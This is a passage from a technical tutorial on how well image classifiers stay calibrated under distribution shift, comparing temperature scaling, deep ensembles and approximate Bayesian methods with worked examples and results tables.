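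Developers can repair this kind of miscalibration without new labels if they know the new proportions. They weight each old labelled example by its group's new share divided by its old share. Group A's share has fallen from 50% to 10%, so its examples get a weight of 0.2, and group B's get 1.8. The weighted rate among the old examples is then 0.72, which is the correct forecast. These weights are much harder to estimate for photographs, which have no simple list of groups. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a calibration method for covariate shift and reports lower calibration error in simulations with normally and uniformly distributed inputs.

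### Inputs that carry less information

Suppose two equally common classes produce a measurement $x$ that averages 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, with normally distributed noise of variance $v$. The true probability of class 1 is $\sigma(2x/v)$. A classifier trained on data with $v = 1$ learns $\sigma(2x)$, so at $x = 1.1$ it gives class 1 a probability of 0.90, which is correct. If a worse instrument doubles the noise variance, the true probability at the same measurement is only 0.75, but the classifier still gives 0.90.

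Across all measurements, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, while average confidence rises from 84% to 86%. The extra noise produces more measurements far from zero, where the classifier is most confident.

A temperature of 2 would restore calibration exactly, but the best temperature on the old data is 1, because the classifier was already calibrated there. If the variance were 3, the right temperature would be 3, so no single temperature works at every noise level. Weighting the old examples does not help either, because the label probabilities at a given measurement have changed.

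*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) similarly distinguishes covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and answers remains valid, from its own experiments, where the input contains less information about the answer.

Corrupted photographs have features of both cases. Blur removes information, but it is also visible, so a network could learn to be less confident on blurred images. Training only on sharp photographs does not reward this.

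### Confidence far from the training data

The classifier in the example grows more confident on extreme measurements because its logit is proportional to $x$. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that deep ReLU networks behave similarly.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, it must therefore eventually enter a region and stay there. From that point on, the logits are

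$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network, and it covers almost every direction.

Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence with distance. If the gap between two logits grows by 1 per unit of distance, the confidence at a distance of 10 is 0.99995. A temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.993, but it reaches 0.99995 again at a distance of 20.

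The result holds for any loss and any amount of training data, so it comes from the architecture, not from cross-entropy or overfitting. Other designs can avoid it. In a radial basis function network, for example, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, the logits approach zero and every class gets a probability close to $1/K$.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues tested its construction by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. After Hein and colleagues brought the pixels back into the allowed range, at least 98.7% of the images still received confidence above 95%.

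They also measured average confidence on images from other datasets and on random noise, both before and after altering the noise to raise the confidence. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, for which the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. The last column is for a network with extra training that penalizes high confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them:

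| Images | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the network is less confident on the unaltered unfamiliar images than on its own test images, but still far too confident. On the altered noise, it is almost completely certain. The extra training nearly eliminates confidence on noise and greatly reduces it on house numbers, without raising the test error. It has no effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. As the theorem predicts, the network with extra training still becomes 99.9% confident if the noise is multiplied by a large enough factor. The median factor needed is 45, compared with 8 after ordinary training. Approximate Bayesian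 inference is another proposed solution.

Most of these images belong to none of the network's classes, so any confidence it assigns to a class is too high. Measuring calibration under shift requires unfamiliar inputs that still belong to one of those classes.

### Calibration as images become more corrupted

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty as the data moved further from the training distribution. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested each network on corrupted versions of its own test images. They used 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity, giving 80 shifted test sets for each network.

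They also trained a network with three hidden layers on the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million examples, to predict whether people would click on ads. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

In every case, they fitted the temperature on ordinary validation data. These are the quartiles of ECE over the shifted test sets:

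| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | None | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

On both image datasets, temperature scaling lowered the ECE at every quartile but left large errors under strong shift. The upper quartile for CIFAR-10 was still 0.180. Compared with the uncorrected network, the ECE was 61% lower at the median and 38% lower at the upper quartile. These comparisons are approximate because the two methods' quartiles may come from different corruptions. Deep ensembles had the lowest median and upper-quartile ECE on ImageNet and did best on most of the study's measures.

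On Criteo, temperature scaling increased the ECE at every quartile, and the median NLL rose from 0.788 to 0.829. One possible explanation is that the network was slightly underconfident on ordinary data, because it had seen each example only once and had little opportunity to overfit. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence, but confidence should fall when the features become unreliable.

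Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually lead to better calibration under shift. They mainly compare different methods applied to similar networks. Temperature scaling is a clear example, because its single parameter contains no information about how the data will change.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The temperature was fitted on clean images and was probably close to 1, since scaling barely changed the ECE.

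### Larger models

Minderer and colleagues tested their image classifiers on a similar set of corrupted ImageNet photographs and on three collections of natural images. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose creators closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard for a ResNet-50 to classify.

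Error rate and ECE generally rose as the corruption got stronger, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for other families. This held before and after temperature scaling. Larger models tended to have a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling, but under strong corruption they had a lower ECE in most families.

Larger models had this advantage partly because they made fewer mistakes on the corrupted images, and an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. This limit also helps explain why Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration on the shifted datasets.

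Increasing model size alone may not improve calibration under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong shift. Their networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, whereas the largest ViT and MLP-Mixer models were trained on far larger datasets. Dogah cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets both tended to improve calibration under shift.

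Minderer and colleagues also found that model families with high accuracy and low ECE on ordinary photographs usually had both on the shifted datasets. This is consistent with the conclusion of Ovadia and colleagues, because a better family may have learned features that remain useful on new images, whereas tuning the temperature only rescales the logits.

The results are less precise on natural images than on corrupted ones. With 100 bins, a perfectly calibrated network could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.04 on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2 and 0.05 on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A. Small differences between models on these datasets may therefore be noise.

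Another problem with ImageNet-A is that it contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it exaggerates overconfidence in that network and probably in similar ones. Suppose a calibrated network gives each of 1,000 images a confidence of 0.8 and is wrong on 200 of them. If we keep only those 200, its accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 0.8. The network now looks severely overconfident, although neither it nor the images have changed.

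### When two errors cancel

Hekler and colleagues studied underconfident classifiers that seem to contradict the rule that shift worsens calibration. As corruption increased, ECE rose for ResNet, ViT and Swin but fell for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, even though these three newer networks also made more mistakes. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

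Hekler and colleagues explain that shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. In an underconfident network, this partly offsets the original error.

The earlier example with noisy measurements shows how far such an offset can go. Compare the calibrated classifier, $\sigma(2x)$, with a second one that outputs $\sigma(x)$. At $x = 1.1$, the first gives class 1 a probability of 0.90 and the second gives it 0.75:

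| Variance of the noise | True probability | Error of $\sigma(2x)$ | Error of $\sigma(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training data) | 0.90 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | +0.27 | +0.12 |

Neither classifier adjusts to the noise. The second classifier's calibration error shrinks when the variance doubles to 2 only because its probabilities were initially too low by the right amount for that variance. With still more noise, it becomes overconfident too.

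Temperature scaling removes this accidental protection. The best temperature for the second classifier on the training distribution is 0.5, which turns it into the first classifier. It is then perfectly calibrated on that distribution, but its calibration is 15 points worse at a variance of 2.

EVA behaved similarly. At the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The study's three more flexible recalibration methods also raised it at these levels, and all four methods raised it on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, which remained underconfident even under severe shift, recalibration helped on ImageNet-V2 but raised ECE on ImageNet-A. For ResNet and ViT, which were initially overconfident, recalibration helped on both datasets, though less on ImageNet-A.

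This pattern suggests that a temperature above 1 tends to help under shift, even if it is too low, because shift usually makes networks more overconfident. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and can do harm. This would also explain the results on Criteo if that network was underconfident to begin with.

Cancellation does not explain all of the newer networks' robustness. Hekler and colleagues report that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy less in the newer networks than in the older ones. Recalibration on ordinary images should remove most of the initial underconfidence. It made EVA's calibration under severe shift worse, but EVA and the other newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones.

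Measuring average confidence minus accuracy before and after the shift can separate real robustness from cancellation. A change from −9 points to −2 is as large as a change from 0 to +7, but ECE would fall in the first case and rise in the second. Comparing networks after temperature scaling on ordinary data serves the same purpose. Minderer and colleagues did this partly to keep average overconfidence or underconfidence from hiding other differences.

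The improvement under shift did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, and ConvNeXt's was the lowest overall. The researchers infer that the pattern on ImageNet came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from the architectures.

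### Real shifts and the cost on ordinary data

Artificial corruptions are easy to control, but real changes may affect networks differently. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. These shifts included wildlife cameras in new places, types of animals missing from the training set, mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides stained at other hospitals, and sketches in place of photographs. They tested five training losses, each with ten recalibration methods.

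Without recalibration, the best training method under shift combined label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions. For models trained from scratch, it gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

The most effective recalibration method for a single model, from Roschewitz and colleagues, adds photographs of textures unrelated to the task to the held-out data before fitting a temperature as usual. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary examples and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift on both natural and medical images, and worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for the purpose, which sets a separate temperature for each input.

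Textures raise the fitted temperature because the loss on a texture is lowest when all classes have the same probability. But the same temperature also applies to ordinary inputs. In the example with noisy measurements, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 0.90 to 0.81, which is 9 points too low on the original data and 6 points too high when the variance doubles. Without temperature scaling, the forecast is correct on the original data and 15 points too high when the variance doubles.

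Roschewitz and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off on five of the eight tasks. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary data, most noticeably when the methods used textures. Combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty often worsened calibration on ordinary data too. All of these methods lower confidence in advance, so at least some of their benefit under shift probably comes from offsetting the overconfidence that shift causes. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely a shift is and how much harm overconfidence would do.

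Starting from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied dataset, avoided this drawback. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned several of them, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found them better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on ordinary data and under shift. The advantage held for every recalibration method they tested, and a further comparison indicated that it came from pretraining rather than the models' larger size. Ensembles improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

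Features that separate the classes well on both old and new data would produce this double improvement, because inputs with the same output would then differ less in their true class rates. Alternatively, the shifts may have been smaller for these models. Pretraining images from the web probably include many sketches and paintings, so these may be new only for the fine-tuned final layers. This explanation is less likely for mammograms or stained tissue, although one of the models used for the medical tasks had been trained on biomedical images.

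## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained separately from different random initializations. It averages their predicted probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. Averaging usually raises accuracy and never raises average confidence, so it tends to correct overconfidence. For the same reason, an ensemble of calibrated networks can be underconfident.

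### Procedure and first results

Each of the $M$ networks starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper loss such as cross-entropy. The ensemble gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

where $p_k^{(m)}(x)$ is the probability from network $m$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. They also describe an optional step, adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example that they have altered slightly to raise the loss. On house numbers, this step helped a single network a little, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

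They tested ensembles of up to ten Inception networks, a convolutional design, on ImageNet:

| Networks | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

On both measures, five networks give almost 90% of the improvement that ten give. The table shows that the probabilities improved, but it doesn't show that calibration improved, because NLL also depends on accuracy.

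The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, which belong to none of the ten classes. As they added networks to the ensemble, its predictions for letters spread probability more evenly over the classes. On a mixed test set of digits and letters, the ensemble made fewer confident mistakes than MC-dropout, a Bayesian approximation.

### Why random starts produce different networks

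Averaging identical networks would change nothing, so an ensemble needs members that make different predictions. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples if it is as large as the original dataset. In experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, bagging made the results worse, whereas random initialization and random ordering of the data made the members different enough.

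The training loss of a deep network has many minima, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. If there were only one minimum, every network would end up in the same place and random starts would not help. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, note that a method which explores only the neighbourhood of one solution covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities. They add that many minima are copies of each other. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

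Different weights are therefore not enough, because an ensemble's benefit depends on how often its members' predictions differ. Networks that fit the same training labels have to agree on the training examples, but those labels don't fully determine their predictions on new inputs. The members can therefore disagree on new inputs, where a single network's confidence is also least justified.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

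Let $\hat{k}$ be the class that the ensemble predicts. Each member gives $\hat{k}$ at most as much probability as it gives its own top class, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}_{\hat{k}}(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k\, p^{(m)}_k(x)$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The two are equal when all members predict the same class, so averaging lowers confidence only on inputs where the members disagree about the most likely class.

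Consider two networks for a two-class problem. Each is right on 85% of inputs and always has a confidence of 0.95, and they disagree on 10% of inputs. Where they agree, the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. Where they disagree, one gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, so the average is 0.5. Overall, the ensemble's confidence is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

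Each network is right on 85% of inputs, and exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so both are right on 80%. The ensemble is right on these and on half of the inputs where the networks disagree, so its accuracy is also 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.10 to 0.055.

Now suppose that each network has a confidence of 0.85 and is perfectly calibrated. The ensemble's confidence is then 0.815, and it is underconfident by 0.035. The table also gives the NLL for both cases:

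| Forecast | Confidence minus accuracy | NLL | NLL with the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence 0.95 | +0.100 | 0.493 | 0.423 |
| Ensemble of two such networks | +0.055 | 0.410 | 0.383 |
| One network, confidence 0.85 | 0 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| Ensemble of two such networks | −0.035 | 0.389 | 0.383 |

In the second case, averaging improves the NLL although it slightly worsens calibration. The ensemble distinguishes inputs on which its members agree, where it is right 89% of the time, from inputs on which they disagree, where it is right half the time. A single network in this example has the same confidence on both. This gain in refinement outweighs the calibration loss.

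An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities never has a higher NLL than the members' average NLL. This holds on every example because $-\log p$ is convex, so the loss of the average probability is at most the average of the losses. The ensemble's ECE, however, can be higher than the members' average ECE.

With more than two members, accuracy usually rises too, because a majority can outvote a mistaken member. The higher accuracy further reduces overconfidence but worsens underconfidence. Suppose three networks are each right 85% of the time, all agree on 88% of inputs, and are 87% accurate as an ensemble. If each has a confidence of 0.95, the ensemble's confidence is 0.914, so it is overconfident by 0.044. If each is instead calibrated, with a confidence of 0.85, the ensemble's confidence is 0.822, so it is underconfident by 0.048.

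### Ensembles of calibrated networks

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, use the inequality to show that an ensemble must be underconfident if its members are calibrated and it is more accurate than they are on average. The average confidence of calibrated members equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed that. If the ensemble is also calibrated, its accuracy cannot exceed that average either. Wu and Gales state this for groups of inputs with similar confidence, assuming that the groups are the same for the ensemble and its members. The argument does not need this assumption for averages over all inputs.

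Rahaman and Thiery measure the effect for two classes with a score that is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With $Y$ equal to 1 or 0 and $p$ the predicted probability of class 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = E\big[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the squared error that the classifier actually makes, and the second is the squared error it would make if its probabilities were correct. For an equally weighted ensemble,

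$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\mathrm{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} E\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big]$$

The subtracted term is zero only if all members make the same predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. The average of two different calibrated classifiers is therefore never calibrated. In the example with two networks, the score falls from 0.09 to about 0.05 if the members are overconfident, and from zero to about −0.02 if they are calibrated.

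Their experiment on CIFAR-100, with the full training set of 50,000 images, shows how large the effect can be:

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNets | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single ResNets after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble of unscaled ResNets, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

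Averaging lowered the ECE of the overconfident networks but raised the ECE of the nearly calibrated ones to more than six times its earlier value. Rahaman and Thiery describe the ensemble of nearly calibrated networks as extremely underconfident.

The first ensemble was probably underconfident too. The single networks' average confidence was at most their accuracy plus their ECE, or 80.6%, and the ensemble's could not be higher. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, it could be overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average, so part of its 5.9% ECE must come from underconfidence. This fits the researchers' remark that the best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments. Here, ensembling reduced ECE by replacing large overconfidence with a smaller error that was at least partly underconfidence.

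### Ensembles and data augmentation

Many training recipes now lower confidence on their own, which leaves less overconfidence for an ensemble to correct. Rahaman and Thiery studied this with Mixup, the method that trains a network on weighted averages of inputs and labels. They used small training sets and ensembles of 30 networks:

| Training data | Accuracy gain from averaging | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble then temperature |
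|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 4.2 points | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 8.5 points | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 images | 3.1 points | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 1,000 images | 2.2 points | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |

Averaging networks trained with mixup made every ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration worsened because mixup and averaging both lower confidence. On the small CIFAR-10 set, mixup alone reduced a single network's ECE from about 21% to 7% and made it more accurate. Averaging then raised ECE from 7.3% to 12.4% with four networks and to 13.9% with fifteen, so most of the increase came from the first few networks. The Brier score improved throughout.

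These results come from experiments with very little data, and the temperatures for CIFAR-10 came from only 50 validation images, so the 4.9% figure varied by about three points between validation sets. But the mechanism does not depend on the amount of data. Any recipe that leaves single networks calibrated or underconfident, including label smoothing, should cause the same problem.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen et al., 2021) addresses this problem with a method called CAMixup, which Rahaman and Thiery call a promising solution.

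The interaction also explains much of the disagreement about whether ensembles improve calibration. Early studies mostly averaged overconfident networks and found that ensembling improved calibration, while later studies that started with calibrated or underconfident networks found the opposite.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

A developer can fit a temperature for each network before averaging, or a single temperature for the ensemble afterwards. In theory, fitting it afterwards is better on ordinary test data, because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that it also worked better in practice on most measures and datasets. They also tried giving all the networks one shared temperature, chosen so that their average fit the validation data. This worked about as well, and left each network slightly overconfident, which offset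 the confidence lost in averaging. Wu and Gales also recommend calibrating the final prediction, and propose using different temperatures for different ranges of the predicted probabilities.

Under distribution shift, temperature scaling can work better before averaging than after. Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three models drawn at random from those they had trained for the task. The models could differ in architecture, so these ensembles were probably more varied than ones whose models differ only in their random initialization. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than single models, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. Scaling before averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than scaling afterwards. On ordinary data, scaling afterwards was better for five of the eight tasks.

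The example with two networks can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that a shift reduces each network's accuracy from 85% to 78% and raises the share of disputed inputs from 10% to 20%, while each network stays as confident as before. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then:

| Forecast | Ordinary data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 0 | +0.070 |
| Ensemble, calibrated before averaging | −0.035 | 0 |
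| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 0 | +0.031 |

Calibrating first leaves the ensemble underconfident, and the shift then cancels this error, as it can for any underconfident classifier.

The last row shows a second benefit that does not rely on cancellation. This ensemble starts out calibrated, yet the shift harms it less than half as much as it harms the single network. Its members disagree more often under the shift, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. Temperature scaling cannot respond this way because it uses the same temperature for every input. The benefit disappears if a shift leads all the members to make the same mistakes.

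Adding unrelated textures to the calibration data helped single models under shift but often hurt ensembles. It raised their ECE on shifted mammograms, retinal images and tissue slides, and did more harm on ordinary data, probably because textures and averaging both lower confidence and together lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging if the goal is robustness to shift. Without recalibration, training the members with label smoothing and a confidence penalty improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but often worsened it on ordinary data.

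### Satellite images under cloud

The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* compared ensembles with temperature scaling under simulated cloud and found that ensembles only partly reduced miscalibration. At the third of five cloud levels, ensembles lowered the average ECE of eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images by about 0.04, from 0.400, while temperature scaling hardly changed it. For seven models pretrained on everyday photographs, ensembles lowered the average ECE by less than 0.01, and temperature scaling raised it from 0.241 to 0.251.

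The results also varied between models. Ensembles lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 models at the third level of cloud but for only nine at the fifth. For Prithvi, they lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

This is a weak test of deep ensembles, however, because the members were five linear classifiers that all used the output of the same fixed network. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier on fixed features has no separate local minima, so different random starting weights create little variety. If cloud distorts the shared features, it can cause errors in all five classifiers at once. The single classifier in the comparison was also trained with a different optimizer, which could account for some of the larger improvements. The study shows that this low-compute kind of ensemble does not fix calibration under heavy cloud, but five separately trained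 networks might do better.

### Cost and alternatives

An ensemble of $M$ networks has $M$ times the parameters of one network and needs about $M$ times the computation to train and to make each prediction. Developers with enough hardware can train and run the members in parallel, so the ensemble need not take longer than a single network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training a single smaller network to imitate the ensemble when memory is limited, or letting the members share some of their parameters. The satellite study uses an extreme form of sharing, in which the large network runs only once per image and the extra classifiers add little computation.

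*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) asks whether the extra compute is justified. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it was not justified for calibration on ordinary data. A single network with a fitted temperature had an ECE of 2.1%, lower than the recalibrated ensemble's 3.4%, and used a fraction of the compute.

The argument for ensembles is that they give better probabilities overall. In the same experiment, temperature scaling lowered a single network's NLL from 1.17 to 1.07, while the recalibrated ensemble reached 0.770. Most of that improvement came with a rise in accuracy of almost eight points. A larger single network can also be more accurate, so a fair comparison is between an ensemble and a single network with the same total computation, after fitting a temperature to each.

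The evidence on whether larger networks are better calibrated is mixed. Ovadia and colleagues found that widening the network did not improve calibration under distribution shift, while Minderer and colleagues found that larger pretrained models were usually better calibrated under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with size among models trained from scratch. An ensemble of several networks may therefore be a better choice than one wide network when the training set is small.

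Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models also had the advantage when they compared ensembles, so pretraining may matter more than averaging. A developer who can start from such a model should probably do that first, then add ensemble members if reducing the remaining risk of overconfidence under shift is worth the extra computation.

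## Approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference averages predictions over every possible setting of a network's weights, rather than over a few trained networks as a deep ensemble does, and gives more influence to settings that are more probable given the training data. If its assumptions hold, this average is calibrated even when data are scarce. However, nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, and the most accurate approximations have proved fragile under distribution shift.

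### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data are available. After $n$ training examples, which together form the dataset $D$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Minus the log of the right side is the total cross-entropy plus a penalty that comes from the prior. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero, this penalty is weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The Bayesian prediction, called the posterior predictive, uses all the settings:

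$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose two equally probable settings of a binary classifier's weights produce logits of 7 and 1 for a new input. The corresponding probabilities of class 1 are 0.999 and 0.731, which average 0.865. A single network with the average logit of 4 would give 0.982. The averaged probability is lower because raising the logit from 4 to 7 adds only 0.017 to the probability, while lowering it from 4 to 1 subtracts 0.251. As with an ensemble, averaging matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where plausible weight settings can give different predictions.

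If the prior and the model match the process that generated the data, the posterior predictive equals the true probability of each label given the training set. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when data are limited. Clarté and colleagues show that the posterior predictive is calibrated in their linear model, but nobody knows the right prior for the weights of a deep network.

### A temperature for each input

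Often the uncertainty about the weights makes a two-class logit roughly Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average probability is then approximately

$$E[\sigma(a)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The derivation replaces the logistic function $\sigma(a)$ with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, which has the same slope at zero. Averaging $\Phi$ over a Gaussian gives another $\Phi$ with a smaller argument, which the last step converts back into a logistic function.

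A logit with mean 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 if the variance is zero. If the variance is 9, the square root is 2.13, and dividing the mean by it lowers the confidence to about 0.87, close to the exact average of 0.874. The square root acts as a temperature that varies between inputs because $v$ does, whereas temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input.

The formula never changes the sign of the logit, so a Gaussian centred on the trained weights leaves a two-class network's predicted classes, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*).

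### Four common approximations

Practical methods replace the posterior with something easier to sample from:

| Method | What replaces the posterior | Cost before use | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Versions of one network with random units switched off | None beyond training with dropout | One pass per version |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight | Training a mean and a variance for every weight | One pass per sample |
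| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to the weights that training visits near its end | Extra epochs and storage | One pass per sample |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian centred on the trained weights | Measuring the curvature of the loss | Small for the last layer, one pass per sample for all layers |

Dropout is a regularization method that switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, also does this at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes.

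Variational inference chooses the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$E_{w\sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))$$

The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, the result is the $q$ in the chosen family with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Treating the weights as independent makes the problem manageable but ignores their dependencies, and a single Gaussian covers only one region of good solutions.

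The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It sets the covariance of the Gaussian over the weights to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss, so a weight can vary widely if changing it hardly affects the loss. This matrix is too large to compute in full for a deep network, so developers keep only its diagonal, use a compact approximation within each layer (Kronecker factoring), or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

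Kristiadi and colleagues timed these options for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit and 1.7 seconds to predict the test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network's predictions. Prediction took 100 seconds with the diagonal version and 151 with the Kronecker version because both averaged over 20 samples of all the weights.

### Bounded confidence far from the data

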